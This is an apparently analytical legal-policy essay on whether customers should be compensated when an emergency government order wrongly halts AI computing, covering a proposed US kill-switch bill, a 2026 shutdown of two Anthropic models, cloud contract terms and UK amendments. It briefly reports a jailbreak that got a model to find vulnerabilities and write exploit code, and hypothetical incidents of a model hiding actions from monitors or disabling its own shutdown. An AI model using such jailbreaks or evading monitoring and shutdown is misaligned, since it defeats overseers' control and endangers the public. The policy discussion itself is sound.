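# Compensating customers whose AI computing is wrongly halted by emergency order

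## Who is hit when AI computing is halted, and what counts as a wrongful halt

Many companies that train or run AI systems rent chips from a compute provider such as Amazon or Google, or pay a developer for access to a finished model and build their own product on it. An emergency halt is a stop to such a computing job (a workload) or AI service under an urgent government order, before a full hearing. Governments want this power for cases where waiting is dangerous, such as when operators have lost control of a model. But officials who act fast will sometimes be wrong, and the customers who lose their computing will often be people nobody suspected of wrongdoing. This raises the question of whether the law should provide compensation for those customers and, if so, who should fund it. Nobody appears to run such a scheme for AI yet.

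### From report to shutdown

A halt starts when a requester, which may be an agency, a company or a private person, reports a danger or applies for an order. An ordering authority, such as a government department or a court, decides whether to act. If it issues an order, the addressee, usually a compute provider or an AI developer, carries it out, and customers' service stops.

Customers have little part in the process for halting an AI system under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, TechTarget reported. The draft text of 13 July gives this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence, the Homeland Security Secretary must find that a "covered incident" has occurred, and may then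 order a "covered entity" to take proportionate action, up to shutting the system down. Covered incidents include a system hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism, and a system causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct its developer did not intend. A covered entity is a company that operates a very large AI system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

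Once the order arrives, the company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its operating records, confirm that it has complied, and tell operators and users about the order "to the extent practicable". The procedure gives customers nothing beyond this notice. Only the covered entity may ask the Secretary to reconsider, and it must do so within 48 hours. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and the request is treated as refused if no answer comes. The halt stays in force throughout, so a customer could be without service for a week before anyone rules on the covered entity's first objection. The covered entity may also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days, but the draft gives customers no right to do so.

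An emergency order is addressed to the computing company rather than its customers because an official with hours to act cannot hear thousands of customers and may not know who they are. But the company represents their interests poorly. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company that violates the emergency provisions faces a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. Its safest course is to comply quickly and read a vague order broadly, even where a narrower reading would have kept most customers' computing running.

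An emergency order may also affect customers who don't deal directly with the company that receives it. Suppose a developer rents chips from a compute provider, a software firm pays the developer for access to a model, and a hospital uses the firm's software to write up patient notes. An order to the developer would cut off both the software firm and the hospital, even though the hospital may never have heard of the developer. A company that only rents out chips would not be a covered entity under the House draft, since it does not operate the AI system, but orders under a different statute could go to compute providers and halt every workload in a building. The shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026 is the closest real example of losses spreading this way.

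### Five senses of "wrongful"

People who agree that customers deserve payment for a "wrongful" halt may be thinking of quite different halts. The word has at least five meanings here, and a single halt can fit several of them.

A halt is unlawful if it has no legal basis. Under the House draft, the Secretary must determine that an incident has already occurred, so an order based only on fear of a future incident would be unlawful, even if the fear was reasonable.

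A halt is unfounded if the suspected danger did not exist. For example, an agency might order a shutdown after learning that a model has gained access to its own weights, when an engineer at the developer had approved the access for a routine backup. The agency might have found this out with one phone call.

Sometimes an official could not have avoided a mistaken halt by checking first. For example, monitoring records might appear to show a model disabling its own shutdown mechanism, outside experts might read them the same way, and the Secretary might order a halt. Three weeks later, investigators trace the entries to a fault in the logging software. The halt was unfounded, but ordering it was a reasonable mistake given the evidence at the time. Whether the customer is compensated depends on whether the statute judges the halt by what the official could have known or by what turned out to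 be true. The customer receives nothing under the first standard and full compensation under the second. Much of the disagreement about compensation is over this choice, because competent officials acting in an emergency will probably make reasonable mistakes more often than they break the law.

An overbroad halt stops more computing than necessary. Suppose one account is using a model to prepare a cyberattack, and the order shuts the model down for everybody, although suspending that account would have ended the attack. A translation agency with no link to the attacker loses a week of work. The agency is a bystander customer, one that loses service although nobody suspected its own workload. The House draft would require companies to be able to suspend single accounts, so the narrower order should often be available. But if the model itself is the danger, a full shutdown may be the only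 order that works, and the agency loses just as much from a correct order. Defining "wrongful" will not settle whether to pay bystanders in that case, because the answer depends on who should bear the cost of public safety.

Finally, the report that prompted the halt may be false. For example, a competitor might send the agency doctored records, leading it to order a shutdown in good faith. To the agency, this may look the same as a reasonable mistake, but someone caused the loss on purpose and could be made to pay for it.

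### Three ways to pay

With compensation from public funds, the government pays the customer out of its budget or a dedicated fund. The legislature sets the conditions, so it can limit the scheme to unlawful orders or extend it to bystanders harmed by lawful ones. The customer does not need to find a wrongdoer, let alone one with the money to pay. Taxpayers bear the cost unless the legislature funds the scheme through a levy on the industry.

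A security bond is money or a guarantee that the party requesting a restraint posts in advance. If the restraint proves wrongful, the restrained party can claim against the bond. Courts use these bonds with temporary restraining orders, which freeze a situation for a short time until a hearing. A bond requires an applicant who can be ordered to post it, so it fits badly with the House draft, in which the Secretary acts on the department's own determination and there is no applicant. To protect customers, the bond would also have to name them as beneficiaries, because otherwise only the order's addressee could claim.

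The remaining design makes anyone who triggers a halt with a knowingly false notice liable for damages. This puts the cost on the person most to blame and costs taxpayers little. But to be compensated, the customer has to identify that person and prove they knew the notice was false, and the person has to be able to pay.

The table sets each design, in its plainest form, against the five senses.

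| Why the halt was wrongful | Public funds | Security bond | Damages for a false notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | Pays | Pays, up to the bond | Pays only if the notice was also knowingly false |
| Unfounded | Pays if the test is what was true | Pays if the test is what was true | Pays only if the requester knew |
| Reasonable mistake | Pays only if the scheme ignores fault | Depends on the court's test | Pays nothing |
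| Overbroad | Pays if bystanders may claim | Pays only if the bond covers customers | Pays nothing for an honest notice |
| False report | Pays, and the state can pursue the requester | Pays, up to the bond | Pays if the customer proves knowledge |

The usual model in discussions of false notices is section 512(f) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US statute under which copyright owners send notices to online platforms to have material taken down. Section 512(f) makes people who knowingly misrepresent that material is infringing liable for actual damages, which the claimant has to prove. Discussions often wrongly assume that it sets a fixed penalty per false notice, perhaps because US copyright law does provide statutory damages, meaning a sum or range payable without proof of the exact loss, for infringement itself. A statute that promised a halted customer, say, $10,000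 for each false report would be a new design, and the DMCA's record would not be evidence that it works.

### What customers get today by contract

Without a statute, a customer's most direct source of compensation is its contract with the compute provider, but it can recover very little under the large providers' standard terms.

Under its customer agreement of 1 June, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing business, may suspend a customer immediately if the customer's use could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. It may also terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", so an informal request may be enough. If the halt causes AWS to miss its obligations, a force majeure clause, which excuses a party for events beyond its control, covers "acts or orders of government". The clause does not excuse the customer from paying its bills.

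When an AWS contract ends in the ordinary way, AWS keeps the customer's data for 30 days and lets a customer who has paid what it owes retrieve it. AWS does not promise this when it terminates a contract to satisfy a government request. A customer whose only checkpoints (saved copies from which a training run can resume) are on AWS could therefore lose the work already done on the run as well as computing time.

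Under its terms in force in April 2026, Google Cloud may suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes that the law requires it. It promises to lift the suspension once the cause has gone and, if the customer asks and the law allows, to explain the basis for it. That explanation could help a customer who later claims compensation, since it is hard to show that a halt was wrongful without knowing the reason for it. Google's force majeure clause does not mention government orders, but its list of examples is expressly not exhaustive, and an order that Google had no power to refuse fits the general wording on circumstances beyond its reasonable control.

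Providers normally compensate customers for downtime with service credits, which are discounts on future bills. AWS's *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* (2022) sets the credit at 10% of the monthly bill for the affected computing when availability falls just short of the target, 30% when it falls below 99%, and 100% below 95%. The scale in Google Cloud's *Compute Engine Service Level Agreement (SLA)* is similar, though more demanding for a customer running a single machine.

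A customer who spends $100,000 a month on rented machines and loses all of them for 48 hours in a 30-day month has them available for 672 of 720 hours, or 93.3%. If a technical failure on the provider's side caused the outage, AWS would owe a credit of $100,000. Google would owe the same if the machines were spread across several zones (separate parts of a region), and $25,000 if they were ordinary single machines. If a government order caused the outage, AWS would owe nothing, because its credits exclude force majeure events and also any suspension or termination that the customer agreement allows. Google excludes errors "caused by factors outside of Google's reasonable control", which very probably produces the same result. A customer might argue that the order was within Google's control if Google's own lapse had provoked it, but that would help in few cases. NVIDIA's cloud service levels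 also exclude force majeure and permitted suspensions.

It is less clear whether the customer must pay for the hours when its machines were halted. Separately from the credits, AWS promises not to charge for any machine that is unavailable for more than six minutes of an hour, and the list of exclusions does not clearly apply to that promise. But under the customer agreement, the customer owes any fees that it incurs during a suspension and that AWS bills, and AWS may choose to waive fees after a suspension "unless your account is reinstated". Customers whose halt proves wrongful are the most likely to be reinstated, and so the most at risk of having to pay.

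Customers are no more likely to recover the rest of their losses by suing the provider. AWS and Google Cloud both exclude liability for lost profits and revenue, which are likely to be a large part of a halted business's losses. Both cap liability for other losses at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Google lifts its cap for fraud, and AWS lifts its cap for gross negligence for customers in the European Union, but a provider that obeys a government order has committed neither. AWS's US customers must also bring their claims individually, in arbitration or a small claims court, which suits a dispute over one account much better than a halt that costs ten thousand customers a modest sum each.

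Other providers' terms differ in detail. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI computing, limits credits to half of the month's bill in its standard *Terms of Service* (2022), excludes causes outside its reasonable control and gives customers ten days to claim. A Microsoft online subscription agreement last updated in March 2019 lists five grounds for suspension but does not expressly include a government order. A halted customer could therefore argue that Microsoft had no contractual right to cut it off. Even if that argument succeeded, the customer would recover little, because Microsoft excludes liability for business interruption and lost revenue and applies the same 12-month cap.

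These are all standard terms, and the biggest buyers do not have to accept them. CoreWeave supplies Meta under a separate master agreement, and a customer of that size can ask for its own rules on suspension and refunds. Smaller firms mostly accept the terms on the provider's website. But even a well-negotiated contract binds only the provider, which in most of these cases had no choice about the halt. The customer has no contract with the official who ordered the halt or the person whose report led to it.

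## The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models and who bore the loss

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an urgent order to Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. The order required a licence before any foreign national could use two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to the newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

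### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive security work and put Fable 5 on general release with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round those safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

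Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it on a call with White House officials that was meant to be about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

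Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m. The letter gave no specifics either, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so the company could only tell customers what it understood the reason to be.

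Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identified two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering unacceptable risks that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees because the department treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

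Mayer Brown considered much of this new. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still pending in Congress. There was also no precedent for using a rule about particular countries' military intelligence to require a licence for every foreigner. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

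The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw and the German broadcaster DW described. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's platforms on 1 July, and customers who used it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft got it back soon afterwards.

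### What customers lost and what they got back

The order targeted foreigners, but American customers also lost access to the models, as did users in allied countries. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating both at the time.

Most customers probably lost less than they would have if the order had halted rented chips. They could fall back on Anthropic's other models, which kept running. The order did not interrupt customers' training runs or put their checkpoints at risk. Few businesses could have come to depend on a model that had been on sale for three days, though the same order six months after launch would have done much more damage.

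Anthropic apologised to customers on 12 June and thanked them for their patience on 30 June, but neither post offers a refund. The only known refund terms come from a Forbes report that Tech Jacks Solutions summarised in *AI Models News* (2026). Subscribers who had upgraded to a paid plan between 9 and 14 June could reportedly get a prorated refund if they cancelled by 20 June. Tech Jacks Solutions could not confirm those dates on an Anthropic page, and Anthropic's current help page, *Claude Fable models on your plan*, does not mention such an offer.

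If Forbes had the terms right, someone who had subscribed in May got nothing, and neither did someone who kept the subscription and waited. The deadline also passed ten days before the government lifted the controls, when customers could not know how long the halt would last. A customer paying $20 a month was without Fable 5 for a little over 18 days, so even a full refund for that period would have been about $12. As Tech Jacks Solutions pointed out, a refund does not help a team that had built its work around the model and had to move to a weaker one.

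When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it until 7 July. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* reports that this was fewer free days than Anthropic had originally offered. Anthropic later extended the period to 12 July and then to 19 July. It then gave some subscribers free credits, but its *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* describes these as easing the move to pay-as-you-go pricing and does not link them to the halt.

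Customers also got back a somewhat different product. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, and some users complained that the model had become worse. A compensation scheme that covered only losses incurred before service resumed would miss this one.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government, but not Anthropic, in federal court in Washington, D.C., on 23 June. Legion makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers that depends on Anthropic's models. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) places the company in San Jose, while *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (Mealey's, 2026) calls it Canadian. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, whom the order barred directly.

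Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, as MLex reported in *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that the Commerce Department had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. It asked the judge to vacate the directive and to stop the government from enforcing it during the case.

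Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that AI was advancing so fast that the company could never regain the competitive ground it lost during a suspension. This is hard to accept in full, because Legion had used Fable 5 for only three days and any rival using the model lost it at the same moment. But a company seeking a preliminary injunction has to show harm that money could not repair later, so it has good reason to describe its losses this way. To claim compensation, Legion would instead have needed to put a figure on its losses.

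Legion does not seem to have sued for money. Press accounts of the suit describe only requests to lift the order. Sovereign immunity makes money much harder to get from the federal government, and Legion most needed the model. It is unclear whether any other customer claimed money over the halt. A subscriber sued Anthropic for refunds in June, but that case was about whether the company's most expensive plans delivered the advertised usage, according to Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic lawsuit claims it oversold $200 Claude plans* (2026).

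Anthropic kept its distance from Legion's case. When reporters asked, the company pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Anthropic was negotiating with the government that Legion was suing, and a fight in court might have made a deal harder.

Legion dropped the suit after access returned. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The dismissal left that question unanswered. If a statute pays customers only once a court has found a halt unlawful, a government that lifts its order early may never face a ruling. Such a statute would have to let customers seek a ruling after the order has ended.

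### Whether the halt was wrongful

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding over a narrow flaw. It reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to rescind the controls, as Kahn reported in *'Fix this code'* (2026). They argued that the order took a useful tool away from defenders while attackers could use other models.

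The government never published its evidence. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything. Fox Business also reported that the jailbreak gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities, which Anthropic denies. Some outsiders sympathised with the government, including the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that Anthropic had made the case for controls itself by advertising how dangerous its model was (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

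On the technical point, the public evidence favours Anthropic. The company named the models it had compared, and independent specialists reached similar conclusions, although Moussouris got the report from Anthropic. Officials may have had secret evidence that would change that conclusion. The end of the controls does not settle the matter. The government can say that the order forced Anthropic to close a hole, while Anthropic can say that the hole was harmless and was closed at its users' expense.

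The halt may have been unlawful, but no court ruled on it. It was probably unfounded if the supposed danger was that Fable 5 gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Whether officials made a reasonable mistake depends on what they could have checked in the roughly one day between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter. A sensible and perhaps quick first check would have been to try the same requests on a few other models.

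There is also a good argument that the halt was overbroad. The reported flaw was in Fable 5's safeguards, yet the order also took Mythos 5 away from partners Anthropic had chosen because it trusted them. But the government had other worries about Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, wrote that Anthropic had widened access to include a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. For Fable 5, the obvious narrower step was to give Anthropic time to build its new filter, which would have spared customers the halt but left the jailbreak usable in the meantime.

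### Which of the three designs would have paid

Of the three, only compensation from public funds could plausibly have reached Legion, and whether it did would have depended on how the scheme was drafted. A fund limited to halts that a court had found unlawful would have paid Legion nothing. A fund limited to halts where the danger was not real would have required someone to decide a disputed technical question, perhaps using evidence that the government wanted to keep secret. A fund that paid bystanders whether or not the order was justified would have avoided both problems but cost taxpayers more.

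The government could also have argued that Anthropic caused American customers' losses, because the order told the company to keep foreigners out and Anthropic chose to shut out everybody. Legion could at least point to its Canadian developers, whom the order did cover. A statute would need to cover losses from any reasonable way of complying with an order.

A security bond would have paid nothing because there was no applicant. Amazon and the other companies only passed on information, and there would be no applicant under the House draft either. A statute written for AI shutdowns could require a formal application and treat a company in Amazon's position as the applicant. But an official or judge would then have had about a day to set the bond for a product with three days of sales, and Amazon might well have told only Anthropic to avoid posting one.

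A right to damages for a knowingly false notice would almost certainly have paid nothing either. Amazon's report seems to have been true, since the jailbreak worked and Anthropic built a filter to stop it. The dispute was over how much the jailbreak mattered. An honest opinion that a flaw is serious is not a knowing falsehood, even if most experts disagree.

A report of a real flaw could still count as a false notice if the person making it claimed to see a grave danger while privately believing there was none. It could also count if they knew that other models could do the same thing and left that out to make one company look uniquely dangerous. What is known of Amazon's conduct suggests it did neither. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's, and Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. A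 legislature could extend liability to careless or exaggerated reports. That might have given customers a case, but it would also discourage companies from reporting flaws they find.

Even if someone had lied to officials, a customer would have struggled to prove it. The Washington Examiner reported in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* that at least six companies contacted officials, that Amazon's chief executive did so by phone, and that Amazon would not confirm it had tested the model. The customer would have had to find out who said what and then show that the false statement led to the order, which would have been hard because part of the government already wanted controls.

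## What the 2026 shutdown bills say about compensation

The Commerce Department used an export law to stop Anthropic's models because it had no power designed for shutting down a dangerous AI system. In 2026 members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament proposed such powers. None of the proposals would give customers a right to payment after a wrongful halt. The British proposals come closest. They would let a court order compensation after some kinds of shutdown, but only if the company running the halted system applied for it.

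### The AI Kill Switch Act

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors called the use of export law in June awkward and presented their bill as a solution. The bill would solve the government's problem but do little for customers, because the U.S. House of Representatives text contains no compensation clause, requires no security bond and creates no liability for false reports.

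The developer that receives the order would get no money either. It could ask the appeals court in Washington to review the order, but the bill does not authorise the court to award damages. If the developer proved the order baseless, it would win only the right to switch its system back on.

The bill only slightly softens the daily penalties that push a company to switch off too much. The Secretary must hold a hearing before imposing a penalty and must consider any good-faith effort to comply. A minor breach that the company corrects within 30 days does not count. The department faces no penalty for an order that is too broad.

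Some parts of the bill could reduce customers' losses. The Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident, although the bill does not mention weighing the harm to customers. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The Secretary could decide against this requirement, but it would help many customers more than a right to compensation. For example, a hospital that can keep working with last year's model loses much less than one that has to stop and claim compensation later.

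The company's duty to notify users could also be useful if Congress later added a compensation scheme. The company must tell each operator or user, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them. Sending these notices would produce much of the list of possible claimants that a scheme would need, though it would probably miss indirect customers, whom the company may not know.

Those customers would have trouble finding out whether the halt was justified. The Secretary must report to Congress on the reasons for the order, but the bill sets no deadline and does not require the report to cover customers' losses. Non-public information that the company gives the Secretary under the bill would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The exemption protects trade secrets, but it would also withhold the records most likely to show whether the danger was real.

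The bill does little about false reports. It requires companies to report incidents involving their own systems within 15 days of learning about them, but it sets up no procedure for handling tips from outsiders, which the Secretary could still act on. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but that doesn't give a customer whose computing was halted a claim against the person who lied.

The bill might not have applied to the June shutdown. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses in a controlled setting) or other structured testing, and Amazon's researchers probably found the jailbreak through such testing. The bill also leaves the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged, so the department could use them to order another shutdown. If Congress added a compensation clause limited to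 orders under this bill, customers affected by such a shutdown would still get nothing.

### Whether the bill would cover a compute provider

The bill's covered entities include companies that operate a very large AI system or a system that incorporates one. An AI system is "very large" if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices.

This still leaves out a company that only rents out chips, but AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their own platforms. Such a platform is probably a system that incorporates the model, and it clearly makes the model available to others, so the cloud company would be a covered entity if it earned enough from the technology. The Secretary could order the company to stop serving the model. The company could challenge that order, but its customers still could not.

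The $500 million revenue condition is badly drafted because revenue from "such technology" could mean revenue from one model or from all of a company's very large models together. If it means one model, a model launched in June has no revenue from the previous year, and the company could avoid the emergency power until at least the following January. Fable 5 would have been exempt under this reading. Counting all the models together is more sensible, since Congress is unlikely to want to exempt models when they are newest and least understood. But a company fighting an order would have a reason to argue that the condition means one model, and if it won, the halt would have been unlawful.

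The Secretary could also change who is covered, because the bill requires the department to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The department might use this power to include companies that only rent out chips. The Secretary would have to consider small businesses' compliance costs, but would not have to consider the losses of customers whose computing an order might stop.

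The bill will lapse if Congress does not enact it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it, which would be a natural time to add a compensation clause.

### NC12 in the House of Commons

In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a shutdown power as new clause 12 (NC12) of the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, including two Conservatives, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). NC12 would have allowed regulations letting the Secretary of State, a senior minister, order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one.

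The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had suffered a security or operational failure, that AI had caused or contributed to it, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. A minister who made a reasonable mistake would therefore have acted lawfully. The clause requires a failure that has already happened, but Sobel described a somewhat wider power in a debate on 2 June. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records him as saying that it would also apply where there was enough evidence that things were going to go wrong.

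NC12 mentioned compensation in a way that depends on the order of its subsections, which Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) sets out. Subsection (1) covers the minister's power to order a shutdown. Subsection (4) requires data centre operators to prepare for one by installing the necessary equipment, keeping a secure line to the minister and holding regular exercises. Subsection (5) makes it an offence not to meet these requirements.

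Under subsection (6), officials who reasonably believe that someone has committed this offence, or may be about to, can close the premises or turn systems off themselves. Subsection (7) then requires the minister to give the "operator or provider" written reasons and tell it that it can apply to the High Court. Subsection (8) lets the court make any order it thinks fit on that application, including "ordering compensation".

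Compensation is tied to enforcement under subsection (6), not to the minister's shutdown order under subsection (1). Suppose the minister believes an AI system in a data centre is attacking the electricity grid and orders the whole building to shut down. The operator obeys within an hour, and the attack turns out to have come from somewhere else. Because officials never used their enforcement powers, the operator has no clear right to apply for compensation. It could have applied if it had failed to install the required equipment and officials had turned the building off themselves.

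Sobel probably did not intend this. A more generous reading is possible, because the enforcement powers include any action needed to control the risk from an AI emergency, which could cover almost any shutdown. Ministers might also have been able to use the regulations to give operators a wider right. But NC12 would not have required them to, and an operator with large losses would not want to depend on either.

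Customers would have been worse off than operators under both readings. NC12 defines a data centre operator as the person who operates the data centre. It does not define "provider", but uses the word in a provision about notifying whoever ran the systems that officials turned off. A customer renting chips in the building does not fit that description well. The court might have been able to order payment to customers when an operator applied, since NC12 does not specify who receives the compensation, but customers would have depended on the operator to apply and to request payment for them.

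NC12 also does not specify who should pay, what losses count or whether the halt must be wrongful in any particular sense. The government would presumably pay, since the application is about its actions. A judge could award an operator compensation for a minister's reasonable mistake, or refuse it because the minister had acted lawfully. Some older emergency statutes set out when the state must pay, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Under NC12, operators would not have known when to expect compensation until a court had decided the first few cases.

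A British halt could also have lasted longer than the emergency. Before a data centre could reopen, its operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. NC12 makes no exception for mistaken shutdowns, so customers could have had to wait for both even if no incident had occurred. But the minister would have had seven days to give Parliament the reasons for a shutdown order, so customers would probably have learned more, and sooner, than under the House bill.

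MPs debated NC12 on 16 June, four days after the US order to Anthropic. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, cited that order during the debate as an example of the risk of relying on foreign technology. NC12 would not have helped British customers with losses from a US order like that one, because it covered only shutdowns by the British government. MPs never voted on NC12. They rejected three other amendments and then passed the bill, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

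### The House of Lords and the government's answer

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the proposal in the House of Lords in August. He called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. His version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), extends the duties to "AI providers", meaning anyone who makes AI systems available to a large number of people in the UK or to essential services. It also adds a prison sentence of up to two years for failing to meet the requirements.

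This change could have helped some business customers. A software firm that builds a product on a rented model and sells it to hospitals might count as an AI provider, and could then apply to the High Court if officials turned off its own system. But the firm would also take on a provider's duties and risk of prosecution, and it would still have no clear claim if officials turned off the developer's model instead. The hospitals would have no right to apply in either case.

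The new version also contains a drafting error that affects compensation. Adding the prison sentence as subsection (6) moved the enforcement powers to subsection (7), but nobody updated the cross-references. The duty to tell companies about their right to apply to the High Court now depends on the use of "powers under subsection (6)", which contains only the penalties. The court's power to order compensation also refers to the wrong subsection. The error was still in the UK Parliament list on 21 August. A court would probably see what Parliament had meant and correct it, but if the clause had become law in this form, the first company to claim compensation might have had to argue for that correction.

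The Lords considered the bill in Grand Committee on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Peers do not vote in Grand Committee, so an amendment cannot pass there if the government opposes it. The government rejected the idea of a kill switch, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere or if others developed it abroad, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cites the BBC.

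This is a reasonable objection to using a British switch against a model that runs in America. It is weaker when the dangerous system runs in a British data centre, one of the cases Sobel had in mind. The objection is to the shutdown power itself, and does not address whether customers should be compensated if Britain adopts one.

The government has also proposed a different power that could cut customers off from AI. Its amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let ministers, on national security grounds, order providers of essential services to stop using a particular supplier's products. A minister could, for example, tell a water company to stop using a foreign AI model. Because the order would be addressed to the customer, the customer would be better protected than under the House bill or NC12. The minister would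 normally have to consult the customer and the supplier, give reasons and allow a reasonable time to comply, although national security could override the duties to consult and give reasons.

The two clauses that create this power and set out how ministers use it do not provide for compensation. The water company would have to pay for a replacement itself, even if the suspicion about the supplier proved wrong. Ministers could also order the company to keep the direction secret, so customers who lost a service because of the direction might never learn that the government was responsible.

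The bill was still before Parliament in October. On 19 October the government tabled another amendment, intended to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. This appears to be the clause that Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, said would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

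### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to shut them down promptly. If a customer used enough computing to train one of these models, the compute provider would also have had to be able to cut off the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

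SB 1047 gave no official an emergency power to order a halt. The state's Attorney General could have sued a company for breaking the law and asked for an injunction, which a court would have decided under the usual rules. The Attorney General could also have sought damages for breaches of the safety rules, but not for a mistaken shutdown. When shutting down a model, a developer would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Other customers had no comparable protection, and nobody would have owed them compensation.

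California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not include the shutdown requirement.

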